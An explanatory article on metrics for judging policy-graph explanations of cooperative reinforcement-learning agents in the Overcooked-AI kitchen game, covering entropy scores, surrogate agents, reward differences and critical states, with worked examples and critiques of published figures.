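# Metrics for evaluating explanations of cooperative agents' behaviour

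## Policy graphs and the cooperative agents they describe

Metrics for explanations of cooperative agents measure numerically how well a simple model accounts for what two or more software agents do when they work together. Most of these agents are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives a numerical score called the reward, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring more of it. At every moment the agent is in some state, which is the arrangement of everything around it that matters for the task. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state, and this rule may involve chance. In a cooperative task a second agent, the partner, acts in the same surroundings and shares the reward, so the right action for one agent depends on what the other is about to do.

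A policy of this kind is usually a neural network, and reading its weights reveals almost nothing about how the agent will behave. An outside auditor may not have the weights or know what the developers rewarded. *Policy Graphs and Intention* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the explainee, the person or program that receives the explanation, can only observe the agent. People often explain behaviour from observation alone. For example, they see a cleaning robot stop working and roll away, and conclude that its battery is low. They may well be right, but a few observations are not enough to confirm it, and a wrong explanation can sound as good as a correct one.

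A policy graph summarises an agent's observed behaviour. Its nodes are simplified descriptions of the state, and its edges record how often each action and next state was observed. Anyone with enough recordings of the agent can build one, but that doesn't guarantee that the graph explains the agent well. Researchers have studied how good these explanations are mainly in one small video game.

### Overcooked-AI

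Overcooked-AI is a research environment modelled on the commercial game Overcooked. Two agents move around a kitchen made of grid tiles and try to deliver as many onion soups as they can before time runs out. A soup takes three onions, which the agents carry to a pot one at a time. The soup then cooks for 20 time steps, after which an agent scoops it out with a dish and takes it to a service tile. Each agent has six actions: four moves, staying put, and "interact", whose effect depends on what the agent is holding and facing. Two agents cannot occupy the same tile, and if both step towards the same one, one of them is chosen at random to get it.

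What counts as good teamwork depends on the floor plan. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, the longer study from which the 2025 paper grew, used five layouts, and three of them matter most here:

- Simple is a cramped room with a single pot. Either agent can do every job, and the main difficulty is staying out of the other's way.
- Random 0 has a counter down the middle. The agent on the left can reach the onions and dishes, the agent on the right can reach the pots and the service tile, and no soup gets made unless the left agent passes things across.
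- Unident_s also separates the agents, but each side has everything it needs at different distances. One agent could run its half alone. The pair does better if the right agent cooks and the left one serves.

(The other two, Random 1 and Random 3, have narrow corridors in which badly coordinated agents block each other.)

Both agents receive the same reward, whichever of them earned it. In the 2025 paper, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues write that only deliveries earn points and that they trained the agents without intermediate incentives. Other work with the same environment also rewards intermediate steps, giving 3 points for putting an onion in a pot or picking up a dish, 5 for collecting a soup and 20 for delivering it.

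The published scores are hard to reconcile with a score that counts only deliveries, at 20 points each. The best pair averages 387.9 in Simple, which would require more than 19 soups per episode. But Simple has only one pot, each soup occupies it for 20 steps, and an episode lasts at most 400 steps. Filling the pot takes at least two more steps, even if both agents drop in an onion at the same moment, so the maximum is 18 soups, or 360 points. On the finer scale, one soup brings 37 points, and 387.9 would mean about ten soups, which is much more plausible. This calculation does not appear in the papers, and it concerns the reported scores rather than the rewards used in training. The difference matters because an agent that earns points for every onion has a direct incentive to fill pots, rather than filling them only in order to deliver soup.

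### The agents

The studies compare two pairs of agents and a baseline. The first pair, PPO1 and PPO2, learned together from scratch using Proximal Policy Optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The second pair consists of a human-imitation agent (HAg), which copies recorded human play, and a partner (HPPO) trained with the same algorithm to work with it. In the baseline, an agent that picks its actions at random replaces PPO1. Both papers report that this random agent has a 20% chance of taking each action, although six equally likely actions would have a chance of about 16.7% each.

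Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues trained separate agents for every layout and ran each pair for 500 episodes. The mean rewards, with standard deviations in brackets, were as follows.

| Layout | PPO1 and PPO2 | HAg and HPPO | Random agent and PPO2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 387.9 (25.3) | 251.3 (31.6) | 21.6 (16.7) |
| Random 0 | 395.0 (54.4) | 108.0 (46.5) | 7.6 (6.0) |
| Unident_s | 757.7 (53.0) | 102.1 (28.1) | 4.3 (7.3) |

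The jointly trained pair is well ahead throughout this table, and the gap is widest where the agents are physically separated. None of these agents plays ideally. The authors stopped training before the policies settled, so some erratic behaviour remains. They consider this a useful test, because an auditor would have little use for a method that could only explain flawless agents.

The 102.1 in the bottom row can mislead. In Unident_s, the human-imitation agent does all the work, while HPPO, which never trained properly there, behaves more or less at random. The score doesn't show this because the two agents share the reward. An explanation of HPPO's behaviour therefore has to be judged on something other than the number of soups delivered.

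### From recordings to a graph

Building a policy graph begins with recording an agent's behaviour. In the main study, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues recorded 1,500 episodes of up to 400 steps each. For each step, they recorded the full state, the action the agent took and the state that followed.

Raw states are too detailed to count, because two moments that a cook would call the same may differ in some trivial respect, and almost no state would recur. The designer therefore writes a discretiser, a set of predicates (readable statements about the state, such as "the agent holds an onion") that turns each raw state into one node. Four discretisers were written for Overcooked-AI. All of them cover what the agent is holding, the condition of the pot, and the next action on the quickest route to each kind of object or place. That action is a move in one of four directions, "interact" if the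 target is already within reach, or "stay". The discretisers differ only in what they include about the partner.

| Discretiser | Information about the partner | Possible nodes with one pot |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | none | 933,120 |
| D2 | what the partner holds | 4,665,600 |
| D3 | the compass direction in which the partner stands | 7,464,960 |
| D4 | both | 37,324,800 |

The last column is the product of the number of values each variable can take: five for the agent's hands, four for the pot, six for each of six directions, then five for the partner's hands and eight for the partner's position.

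In the 2025 paper, a pot passes through four conditions, labelled Empty, Cooking, Waiting and Finished. The "Cooking" label is misleading because it applies when the pot has one or two onions in it and the agents are still filling it. Once the third onion is in and the soup is actually cooking, the pot counts as "Waiting".

With the nodes fixed, the rest is counting. Let N be the total number of recorded steps, N(s) the number spent in node s, N(s,a) the number of times the agent took action a there, and N(s,a,s′) the number of times that action led on to node s′. Then

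- P(s) = N(s) / N is the share of time the agent spends in the node,
- P(a|s) = N(s,a) / N(s) is the probability of an action, given the node,
- P(s′|a,s) = N(s,a,s′) / N(s,a) is the probability of the next node, given the node and the action.

P(a|s) estimates the agent's policy. P(s′|a,s), which the authors call a world model, estimates how the world responds to the agent's actions. One attraction of the method is that every number in the graph can be traced to particular recorded events.

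Take an invented case. Out of 10,000 recorded steps, an agent in a one-pot kitchen spends 200 in a node where it holds an onion, the pot is directly in front of it, and the pot is "Cooking". So P(s) = 0.02. Suppose these are the things that happened next:

| Action | Next node | Count | P(a\|s) | P(s′\|a,s) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| interact | hands empty, pot still Cooking | 90 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.450 |
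| interact | hands empty, pot Waiting | 60 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.300 |
| stay | same node | 27 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.135 |
| stay | onion in hand, pot Waiting | 3 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.015 |
| up | onion in hand, pot no longer in front | 20 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.100 |

The product in the last column is P(s′,a|s), the probability that the agent takes this action and ends up in that node. The column sums to 1.

In the table, the agent interacts with the pot 150 times, but the pot fills up in only 60 of them. Putting an onion in a pot isn't random, so the uncertainty comes from the discretiser, which uses the label "Cooking" both when the pot has one onion and when it has two. The table also has a row in which the agent stays put and the pot fills anyway, because the partner dropped in the third onion. In a graph of one agent, P(s′|a,s) therefore includes the partner's behaviour as well as the physics of the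 kitchen. This means a policy graph describes an agent with a particular partner, and the counts will change with a different partner even if the agent's policy has not.

### What the counting takes for granted

Multiplying the step probabilities along a path gives the probability of a longer stretch of behaviour. This is valid only under the Markov assumption that, given the current node, earlier nodes do not affect what happens next. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues state this assumption explicitly.

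It fails in the invented node. Suppose that a few steps ago the agent put an onion into an empty pot, fetched another and came back, while the partner was busy elsewhere. The pot then has exactly one onion in it, and the next interaction will certainly leave it "Cooking". The graph still gives that outcome a probability of 60%, because it doesn't record how the agent reached the node. A finer discretiser would fix this by distinguishing one onion from two. More generally, anything the predicates omit about the current state has to be recovered from earlier steps, which a policy graph doesn't store.

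The other problem is that most of a finer discretiser's nodes never come up. Even if no node repeated, 600,000 steps would visit only 1.6% of the 37,324,800 combinations in D4. The comparison is somewhat unfair because most of those combinations cannot occur. For instance, the predicates include tomatoes, which these kitchens don't have, and an agent's position fixes most of the directions. But gaps do appear in practice. When Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues replayed a run of HPPO in Random 0, the agent ended up beside the service tile with soup in its hands and an onion on the counter in front of it. The graph had no node for this situation because it had not come up in any recorded episode. The agent alternated between interacting with the onion's tile and turning to face another way.

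When a state has no node in the graph, the usual remedy is to use the counts of the nearest node that does appear. The designer defines the distance between two nodes as the number of predicates on which they differ. This treats every predicate as equally important, so a difference in the direction of the nearest dish counts as much as a difference in whether the soup is ready. The method also loses some accuracy.

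### Where the method comes from

The idea began with workplace robots. Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, wanted a robot's human colleagues to be able to ask about its behaviour and get an answer in words, since many of them could not read its control code, which might not have helped them anyway. Their algorithms produce these descriptions and answer both general and specific questions. Hayes and Shah applied them to controllers with hand-written rules, simple reinforcement learning that keeps its values in a table, and deep neural networks. A typical answer in this style, that the robot moves north when it is south of the delivery area and has the part, gives the circumstances of the action but not its purpose.

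Later researchers automated the choice of predicates and applied policy graphs to new kinds of agent. Liu and colleagues used decision trees in 2023 to find the predicates automatically, which saves labour but can produce thresholds that mean nothing to a reader. Domènech i Vila and colleagues applied the method to the jointly trained pair in Overcooked-AI in 2022, and the group added the human-imitation agent and its partner a year later. In *pgeon applied to Overcooked-AI to explain agents' behaviour*, Tormos, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2024) presented a software library that builds policy graphs and can also run one as an agent. They argue that policy graphs suit imperfect and human-like agents better than methods that model behaviour as a sequence of plans, because a policy graph assumes nothing about how the agent makes its decisions. The papers from 2024 and 2025 add goals to the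 graph, so that an answer can include the purpose of an action.

The Overcooked-AI studies in this line of work all come from one group of authors, who built the graphs, chose the predicates and devised the scores. This is normal for a young method, but it means the published results show how the metrics behave when used by the people who know them best.

### Reliability and interpretability

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues base their criteria for scoring explanations on four maxims that the philosopher Paul Grice set out in 1975. According to Grice, speakers who are trying to be helpful are clear (manner) and truthful (quality), speak no longer than necessary (quantity) and keep to the point (relation). The same standards apply to explanations, which are also attempts to tell somebody something. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues set length and relevance aside. They adapt truthfulness into reliability,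 which is whether the explanation is correct about what the agent does, and clarity into interpretability, which is whether the explainee can understand and use the explanation.

Interpretability is much harder than reliability to measure without asking people, because it depends on who receives the explanation and not only on the explanation and the agent. The 2025 paper changes the definition slightly, to how much of the behaviour the explainee can comprehend and use. This change matters because the amount can be expressed as a percentage of the agent's time, which a computer can calculate without an explainee.

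Interpretability and reliability can conflict. A complete printout of an agent's code would be perfectly reliable but would help almost nobody understand the agent, while "it makes soup" is clear to everyone but wrong whenever the agent stands idle or walks into its partner. In a policy graph, the choice of discretiser affects both qualities, and the 2024 paper describes the trade-off in two opposite ways. In one passage, more predicates make the graph more interpretable, because they give the explainee a richer vocabulary, but less reliable, because each node has fewer observations behind it. In another, a larger graph is harder to understand, and a small graph is unreliable because its coarse nodes leave the agent's next action uncertain.

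Both descriptions are right because each word covers two things. A reader needs an explanation with enough vocabulary to follow, but short enough to take in. A probability can be off because the node combines different situations or because it comes from only a few cases. The invented node had 200 visits under a discretiser that ignores the partner. Under D4, those visits would spread over as many as 40 nodes, an average of five visits each. If the partner's position affects what the agent does, some of those nodes will predict its next action far better than the original did. But five visits can only yield probabilities of 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%, so one odd episode can change a node's estimate by 20 percentage points.

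## Entropy: how far a graph's states settle what the agent does

If a policy graph were perfect, you could tell from the current node what the agent does next and where it ends up. Entropy measures how far a real graph is from that. It is a static metric, meaning it uses no hypothesis about the agent's goals, and anyone with the counts can calculate it without rerunning the agent.

Entropy is a measure of uncertainty from information theory. An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of information, so rarer outcomes carry more, and entropy is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, four equally likely options have 2 bits, and a certain outcome has 0. An entropy of k bits is as much uncertainty as an even choice among 2ᵏ options, so 1.5 bits is like an even choice among about 2.8 options.

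### The agent's share and the world's share

At any node, an observer may be unsure what the agent will do and, even after seeing the action, unsure which node comes next. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues measure the two together and then separately:

- State entropy: H(s) = −Σ P(s′,a|s) · log₂ P(s′,a|s), summed over every observed pair of action and next node.
- Action entropy: H_a(s) = −Σ P(a|s) · log₂ P(a|s), summed over the actions.
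- World entropy: H_w(s) = −Σ P(a|s) · Σ P(s′|a,s) · log₂ P(s′|a,s), where the outer sum runs over the actions and the inner one over the next nodes.

H(s) is always the sum of H_a(s) and H_w(s). P(s′,a|s) is the product of P(a|s) and P(s′|a,s), and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so H(s) splits into two sums. In the sum that contains log₂ P(a|s), the probabilities of the next nodes add up to 1 for each action, which leaves H_a(s). The other sum is H_w(s).

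At the invented node from the onion example, the agent interacted with the pot 75% of the time, stayed put 15% and moved up 10%, so H_a(s) = 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.15 × 2.737 + 0.10 × 3.322 = 1.05 bits. Interacting led to two next nodes in a 60–40 split, which has an entropy of 0.971 bits. Staying put led to two in a 90–10 split, which has an entropy of 0.469 bits. Moving up always led to the same node, so its entropy is 0. H_w(s) is therefore 0.75 × 0.971 + 0.15 × 0.469 = 0.80 bits, and H(s), the sum of H_a(s) and H_w(s), is 1.85 bits.

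Of those 0.80 bits, 0.73 come from the interactions, where one label covers both pots with one onion and pots with two. Much of the "world entropy" can therefore come from the designer's choice of predicates, which makes the name slightly misleading.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues score a whole graph by averaging over its nodes, weighting each node by P(s), the share of time the agent spends there. The average action entropy is Σ P(s) · H_a(s), and the other two averages work the same way.

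### Results in the kitchen

The table gives the published averages for two layouts, with each cell showing H_a + H_w in bits. Discretiser D1 ignores the partner, D2 includes what the partner holds, D3 includes where the partner stands, and D4 includes both.

| Layout | Agent | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | HPPO | 1.46 + 0.52 | 1.41 + 0.74 | 1.38 + 0.72 | 1.31 + 0.90 |
| Simple | PPO1 | 1.68 + 0.44 | 1.62 + 0.78 | 1.50 + 0.98 | 1.43 + 1.02 |
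| Simple | Random agent | 2.57 + 0.80 | 2.56 + 0.83 | 2.56 + 1.05 | 2.54 + 1.02 |
| Random 0 | HPPO | 1.70 + 0.48 | 1.57 + 0.68 | 1.65 + 0.79 | 1.49 + 0.91 |
| Random 0 | PPO1 | 1.03 + 0.50 | 0.98 + 0.62 | 0.98 + 0.67 | 0.93 + 0.75 |
| Random 0 | Random agent | 2.58 + 0.38 | 2.57 + 0.40 | 2.57 + 0.39 | 2.57 + 0.40 |

The random agent provides a check on the method. Six equally likely actions have an entropy of log₂ 6 = 2.585 bits, and the measured values are just below that. The discrepancy over the agent's action probabilities must come from a mistake in the "20%" figure, since an agent choosing among five actions at 20% each could not have an action entropy above log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits.

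Trained agents are far more predictable. PPO1 in Random 0 has an action entropy of about 1 bit, roughly an even choice between two actions. But predictability is a poor guide to competence. Under D1, PPO1 in Simple, which belongs to the best pair in that layout, has an action entropy of 1.68 bits. HPPO in Unident_s, which contributes nothing to the soup, has 1.86 bits, which is not much higher and is still well below the entropy of choosing evenly among all actions.

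Adding information about the partner lowers H_a for both trained agents. In Simple, HPPO goes from 1.46 bits under D1 to 1.31 under D4, and PPO1 from 1.68 to 1.43. Which information helps more seems to depend on the floor plan. In the cramped room of Simple, knowing where the partner stands reduces uncertainty about PPO1 more than knowing what the partner holds (1.50 against 1.62). In Random 0, where HPPO has to wait for onions and dishes to come across the counter, knowing what the partner holds reduces uncertainty more (1.57 against 1.65). This doesn't prove that HPPO reacts to what its partner holds. A partner with a dish may be a sign that the soup is nearly ready, and the predicates don't record the remaining cooking time.

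#### A fall that was bound to happen

Some of the drop in H_a would occur even if the partner were irrelevant. When a discretiser splits a node in two, the old node's action frequencies are the weighted average of those in the new nodes, and the entropy of an average is never lower than the average of the entropies. So if both graphs come from the same recordings, adding predicates cannot raise the weighted H_a. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues remark that H_a does not always decrease as the discretisers grow more complex, but in their table it rises only between D2 and D3, where one kind of partner information replaces another. It never rises from D1 to D2 or D3, or from either of those to D4.

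If a discretiser is so fine that no node ever recurs, each node has only one recorded action and one recorded next node. Both entropies are therefore 0, but the graph is just a transcript of the recordings and cannot predict anything new.

The random agent's actions do not depend on the state, so any drop in its H_a comes from sparse data. Between D1 and D4, that drop is 0.03 bits in Simple and 0.01 in Random 0, while the trained agents' drops range from 0.10 to 0.25. The comparison is rough because the random agent visits different nodes, but it suggests that most of the trained agents' improvement is real.

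World entropy, by contrast, rises from 0.52 bits under D1 to 0.90 under D4 for HPPO in Simple, and PPO1's more than doubles. It rises because the next node under D4 includes what the partner will be holding and where it will be, so there is more to predict, not because the kitchen is less orderly. H_w therefore measures uncertainty about different things in the two graphs, and its values are not really comparable between them.

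The total, H, has the same problem. For HPPO in Simple, the best discretiser by H is D1, at 1.98 bits against 2.21 for D4, but the best by H_a is D4. A graph with a single node would have a perfect H_w of 0, because the next node would always be the same. Its total could not exceed 2.585 bits, which is lower than any total for the random agent in the table, yet it would explain nothing about when the agent takes which action. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues find no clear winner among the discretisers and suggest breaking ties by the reward that a surrogate agent (an agent that acts from the graph) earns.

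### The traffic light

Even H_a, the more meaningful of the two, treats all decisions alike. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues built a small example to show the problem this can cause. An agent faces a traffic light and can go up, left, down or right. Going up on green earns a reward, going up on red brings a penalty, and nothing else is rewarded or penalised. The agent's actions don't affect the next colour. The light is yellow 50% of the time, red 45% and green 5%.

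The agent plays perfectly. It goes left on yellow, picks left, down or right at random on red, and goes up on green.

Suppose a discretiser can make only two nodes. It can either merge yellow with red and keep green separate, or merge yellow with green and keep red separate. In the merged yellow and red node, the agent goes left during all of the yellow time (0.50) and a third of the red time (0.15), which is 0.65 out of 0.95, or 68.4%. The other values are calculated in the same way.

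| Graph | Node | P(s) | What the agent does there | H_a(s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green isolated | green | 0.05 | up 100% | 0 |
| Green isolated | yellow or red | 0.95 | left 68.4%, down 15.8%, right 15.8% | 1.216 |
| Red isolated | red | 0.45 | left, down and right 33.3% each | 1.585 |
| Red isolated | yellow or green | 0.55 | left 90.9%, up 9.1% | 0.439 |

The weighted averages are

- green isolated: 0.05 × 0 + 0.95 × 1.216 = 1.15 bits,
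- red isolated: 0.45 × 1.585 + 0.55 × 0.439 = 0.95 bits.

So the graph that isolates red scores better, although it obscures the only decision that earns a reward. It shows that the agent occasionally goes up when the light is yellow or green, but not that it always does so on green and never on yellow. An agent acting from this graph would go up on only one green light in eleven, whereas one acting from the graph that isolates green would play perfectly.

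Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues give 0.89 and 0.71 instead of 1.15 and 0.95. Their values do not follow from the probabilities in their example, but the order and the conclusion are the same. The 0.71 is the red node's contribution alone (0.45 × log₂ 3), as if the merged yellow and green node had no uncertainty.

A graph with a separate node for each colour would also have an average H_a of 0.71 bits, all of it from the agent's random choice on red, which no discretiser can remove. The two-node graph that isolates only green adds 0.44 bits to this, and the one that isolates only red adds 0.24. An observer who has just one of the two-node graphs sees only the total and can't tell how much comes from the agent and how much from the discretiser. PPO1's 1.43 bits in Simple are ambiguous in the same way. They may reflect erratic habits left over from unfinished training, circumstances that D4 leaves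 out, or moments with nothing useful to do while the soup cooks. A low H_a means that an observer who knows these predicates can usually guess the action, but a high H_a doesn't show whether the agent or the discretiser makes the action hard to guess.

Adding world entropy reverses the ranking. If each colour is drawn independently with the stated probabilities, H_w is 0.29 bits when green is isolated and 0.99 when red is, so the totals are 1.44 and 1.95. (This calculation is not in the paper, which compares only the action entropies.) But the better graph has the lower total only because green is rare, which makes it easy to guess whether the next light will be green. Isolating any other rare colour would have had the same effect, whether or not it was rewarded.

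### Counting every node equally

The weights seem to be the cause, since green counts for only 5% of the average. Without weighting, the mean entropy is 0.61 bits when green is isolated and 1.01 bits when red is, so the better graph gets the better score.

Unweighted means have a serious defect, though. The graph with three separate colours has a plain mean of 1.585 / 3 = 0.53 bits. Suppose the designer adds a predicate for rain, which the agent ignores. If the predicate applies only on yellow, the graph has four nodes and the mean drops to 0.40. If it applies only on red, the mean rises to 0.79. The weighted average is 0.71 in all three cases. Counting nodes equally gives rare situations more influence whether or not they matter, and makes the score depend on how finely the designer happened to divide the easy parts of the task.

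Liu, McCalmon and colleagues (2023), in *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions*, used an unweighted mean in this way, with some protection. Their method, CAPS, takes fewer than 500 recorded steps from a single agent and groups similar states with a decision tree. Readable predicates supplied by users then serve as labels for the groups. Cutting the tree at different heights gives graphs of different sizes, and CAPS picks the height with the lowest sum of three terms:

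1. the error in predicting how valuable each group of states is to the agent, given the groups that follow it,
2. the mean action entropy of the groups, each counted once,
3. a penalty for every additional node.

The penalty discourages pointless splits, such as splitting yellow by rain. It also guards against a graph that memorises its data, which is a danger with 500 steps.

Liu and colleagues measured the graphs' fidelity, the proportion of the agent's actions that match the graph's predictions. Over about 2,000 steps in each of five tasks, CAPS matched or beat two earlier graph methods in all but one. The exception was Cliffworld, which is simple enough that a rival method could memorise state-action pairs without loss. Fidelity is closely related to action entropy and has the same weakness. A graph of the traffic light that always predicted "left" on green would be wrong only 5% of the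 time.

In the first study with people, 163 online workers looked at a frame from Mountain Car, a task in which a car must first roll backwards to gain enough speed to climb a hill. They had to find the matching node in a graph and predict what the agent would do next. With a CAPS graph, 70% got both right, against 16% and 3% with the two rival graphs. (The figures in the abstract, 80% and 10%, don't match the table of results.) Only the CAPS graph had labels in words, which may account for much of its advantage. The study did not test entropy directly, but it did compare CAPS graphs of different sizes, and the size chosen by the method gave the best combination of low entropy and correct answers.

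The second study asked students how confident they were that they understood the agent, before and after they explored a graph and posed "what if" questions. Confidence rose for 47.7% of them in Mountain Car and 29.4% in Gridworld, a simpler task, although the abstract reports at least 68.2%. The lower percentages slightly underrate the method, because many students started at the top of the scale. Of those who started lower, 75% became more confident in each task. But the study had no comparison group, and students can become more confident without understanding the agent better.

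### Critical states

Liu and colleagues also used entropy to decide which parts of the graph deserve attention. They computed the entropy of the action probabilities from the agent's own network, averaged it over the states in each node, and marked the tenth of nodes with the lowest averages as critical. They acknowledge that this cut-off is arbitrary. The rule also marks some nodes as critical even in a task where no decision matters.

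The idea of a critical state comes from Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*. A critical state is one where the agent's choice of action matters a great deal. A car on an empty motorway can drift or slow down a little without consequences, but a car must brake when the vehicle in front brakes hard. Huang and colleagues reasoned that people only need to see how a robot behaves in critical states, not everything it does.

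Low entropy can indicate critical states because Huang and colleagues trained their agents by maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which adds to the usual reward a bonus for acting randomly. An agent trained this way acts randomly where doing so doesn't reduce its usual reward and decisively where the choice affects the outcome, so a state with low entropy is probably critical. Huang and colleagues point out that ordinary training can produce agents that are nearly deterministic everywhere, in which case every state looks critical.

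Sometimes the rule works well enough. In blackjack, two of the nodes that CAPS marked as critical are those where the player has a strong hand, the dealer has a weaker one, and the agent declines another card. Drawing a card there would often lose the game. The agent's choice varies more when its hand is middling and the dealer's looks good, and in those cases neither option may well be much better than the other.

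With the traffic light, however, the agent's action entropy is 0 on yellow, 0 on green and 1.58 bits on red. A low-entropy rule therefore treats yellow as critical, even though the agent's actions have no effect there. It ranks red as the least important light, although one of the four actions there brings a penalty. Entropy is high on red because the agent chooses freely among the three harmless actions, but it must never take the fourth. Many safety rules likewise forbid one action and leave the rest open.

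Maximum-entropy training would fix only part of this. If the rewards are large compared with the bonus for randomness, the agent would choose evenly among all four actions on yellow (2 bits) and among three on red (1.58 bits), and would go up almost every time on green (nearly 0 bits). Yellow would no longer look critical, but red's entropy would still be much closer to yellow's than to green's, so a rule that picks out only the lowest-entropy states would miss red.

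#### Measuring consequences instead

A second definition from Huang and colleagues avoids the problem. Many training methods learn an action value, an estimate of the total reward that follows from taking a given action in a given state. Under this definition, a state is critical if the best action is worth much more than the average one. Suppose going up earns 1 point on green and loses 1 point on red. The colour that follows doesn't depend on the action, so future rewards cancel out, and the gap between best and average is 0.75 on green, 0.25 on red and 0 on yellow. Liu and colleagues use a similar measure for deterministic agents, the gap between the best and worst actions, which is 1 on green, 1 on red and 0 on yellow, so both measures are above zero on red.

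In practice, too, Huang and colleagues found action values more reliable than entropy, because an agent rewarded for randomness can learn to exploit quirks of its environment to look more random than it is. Their studies with people did not test the entropy rule. They chose the critical states by hand for a study with the video game Pong, and computed them from action values for a driving study. The driving study compared two agents with similar crash rates, one of which failed in some simple traffic situations. Of 60 participants, those who had seen critical states were significantly more willing to take control from the worse driver, while those who had watched a minute of driving or seen a random selection of states were not.

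Liu and colleagues test some consequences directly. They force the agent to take a different action in the nodes marked as critical, let it carry on as usual, and record how long it then needs to finish and how likely it is to fail. This test would expose the danger of going up on red if it were run in that state, but it is run only in states that the entropy rule has selected.

All these remedies require either the agent's learned values or the chance to interfere with its actions, and an outside observer of a cooperative agent may have neither. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues want people to supply the missing information by stating what they think the agent is trying to do, since a statistical search for important states can pick up spurious patterns. They still recommend entropy for the early rounds of designing a graph, before anyone has settled on a list of goals, and suggest relying on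 it less as the graph improves. In *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (2025), a later study of recorded driving, Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tried several discretisers and chose among them by their scores on such goals.

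## Reward comparison: letting the graph play in the agent's place

Entropy gives every decision equal weight, whether or not it affects the result. Comparing rewards avoids this problem. If an agent takes its actions from the graph and earns far fewer points than the original agent, the graph is probably missing something that affects the result. In the traffic light example, the light turns green about 20 times in 400 steps, and each green light is worth one point. The original agent earns about 20 points, as does an agent acting from the graph that isolates green. An agent acting from the graph that isolates red earns about 1.8, so comparing rewards ranks the two graphs correctly, which entropy did not.

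### How a surrogate agent plays

A surrogate agent plays with a policy graph in place of the original's neural network. In Overcooked-AI, each step goes like this:

1. The surrogate observes the full state of the kitchen.
2. The discretiser turns that state into a set of predicates.
3. The surrogate looks up the node with exactly those predicates or, if the graph has none, a similar node.
4. It picks an action using the action frequencies at that node.
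5. The environment carries out the action, the partner acts as well, and a new state follows.

Step 3 needs a rule for how similar a node must be to the current state. In *Explaining the Behaviour of Reinforcement Learning Agents in a Multi-Agent Cooperative Environment*, Domènech i Vila, Gnatyshak and colleagues (2024) accept a node that differs in one predicate. If there isn't one, the surrogate picks any of the six actions with equal probability, so it behaves like the random agent until it reaches a state that the graph covers.

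The surrogate chooses actions using only P(a|s) from the graph. The real kitchen supplies the next state, so the graph's world model, P(s′|a,s), is never used. A graph could therefore pass this test with a poor world model, even though any explanation of where an action leads depends on that model.

There are two ways to pick the action in step 4. A greedy graph keeps only the most frequent action at each node, and a stochastic graph keeps all of them with their frequencies. At the invented node from the onion example, the agent interacted with the pot 75% of the time, stayed put 15% and moved up 10%. A greedy surrogate always interacts with the pot at that node, while a stochastic surrogate does so 75% of the time.

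Greedy graphs are easier to read, and they can improve on the original agent. If the 25% at the invented node are mostly mistakes, the greedy surrogate never makes them. But it can also get stuck. Suppose the graph of an agent in a corridor has two neighbouring nodes, and the most frequent action is to step left in one and right in the other, each at 40%. The original agent soon does something else and moves on, while the greedy surrogate steps left and right until the episode ends.

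### The reward difference

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues define the reward difference over an episode of T steps as

ΔR(T) = E[Σ R(s_t, π(s_t), s_{t+1})] − E[Σ R(s_t, π_PG(s_t), s_{t+1})],

where π is the original's policy, π_PG is the surrogate's, R is the reward for a single step, both sums run from t = 1 to T, and E is the average over episodes. In practice, one runs each agent for a few hundred episodes and subtracts one mean from the other.

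They reason that explaining an agent's actions requires the same facts as choosing them. If the predicates leave out one of these facts, the surrogate has to act without it and should earn less reward. A lower reward would then suggest that the explanations are less reliable, and a difference near zero would mean that the two agents perform about equally well.

### The Cartpole test

The comparison comes from Cartpole, a standard single-agent exercise in reinforcement learning. The agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it, and succeeds if the pole stays up and the cart stays on its track for 200 steps. Hayes and Shah had checked their method's answers against sentences written by human experts. Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao (2021), in *Applying and Verifying an Explainability Method Based on Policy Graphs*, wanted an automatic check, because an answer can make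 sense to a person and still have nothing to do with the agent.

The first surrogate that Climent and colleagues built kept dropping the pole or running off the track. Its ten predicates could describe a pole that was upright, falling or recovering, but not one that leaned to one side and stayed there because the cart was moving under it. The trained agents had apparently learned to use this position. The surrogate worked once the team added two predicates for it, one for each side. This is probably the best argument for the test, because the first graph could already produce answers in plain language, and the gap in its predicates only became clear when the surrogate failed to balance the pole.

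The full experiment used 105 trained agents, 15 at each of seven training lengths from 10,000 to 70,000 steps, with a graph built for each agent. It tested the original agents, their greedy surrogates, two mixtures and a random agent.

| What chooses the action | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original network | 78.65% |
| Surrogate | 78.16% |
| Original or surrogate, by coin toss at each step | 72.95% |
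| Original or a random action, by coin toss at each step | 5.54% |
| Random action | 0% |

The two mixtures are better evidence than the near tie at the top. Making half of the decisions at random ruins the original's performance, whereas letting the surrogate make them lowers it by less than six percentage points. So the surrogate's actions must mostly be compatible with what the original is doing at the time. If the surrogate had reached 78% with an unrelated technique, the mixture of the two would probably have done much worse.

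Compatible actions need not be identical, though. Climent and colleagues ran all the policies on the same random scenarios and used a rank correlation to compare how far the cart moved per step. A value of 1 would mean that the original and the surrogate ranked the runs in the same order by cart movement. The correlation was 0.26 for cart movement and 0.55 for the velocity and rotation of the pole. The two agents therefore moved the cart rather differently, although their success rates differ by half a percentage point. The surrogate also failed more often early on, between about steps 25 and 50, when the pole was far from upright. Climent and colleagues conclude that the graph gives a rough account of the agent's general strategy but may not explain individual runs precisely.

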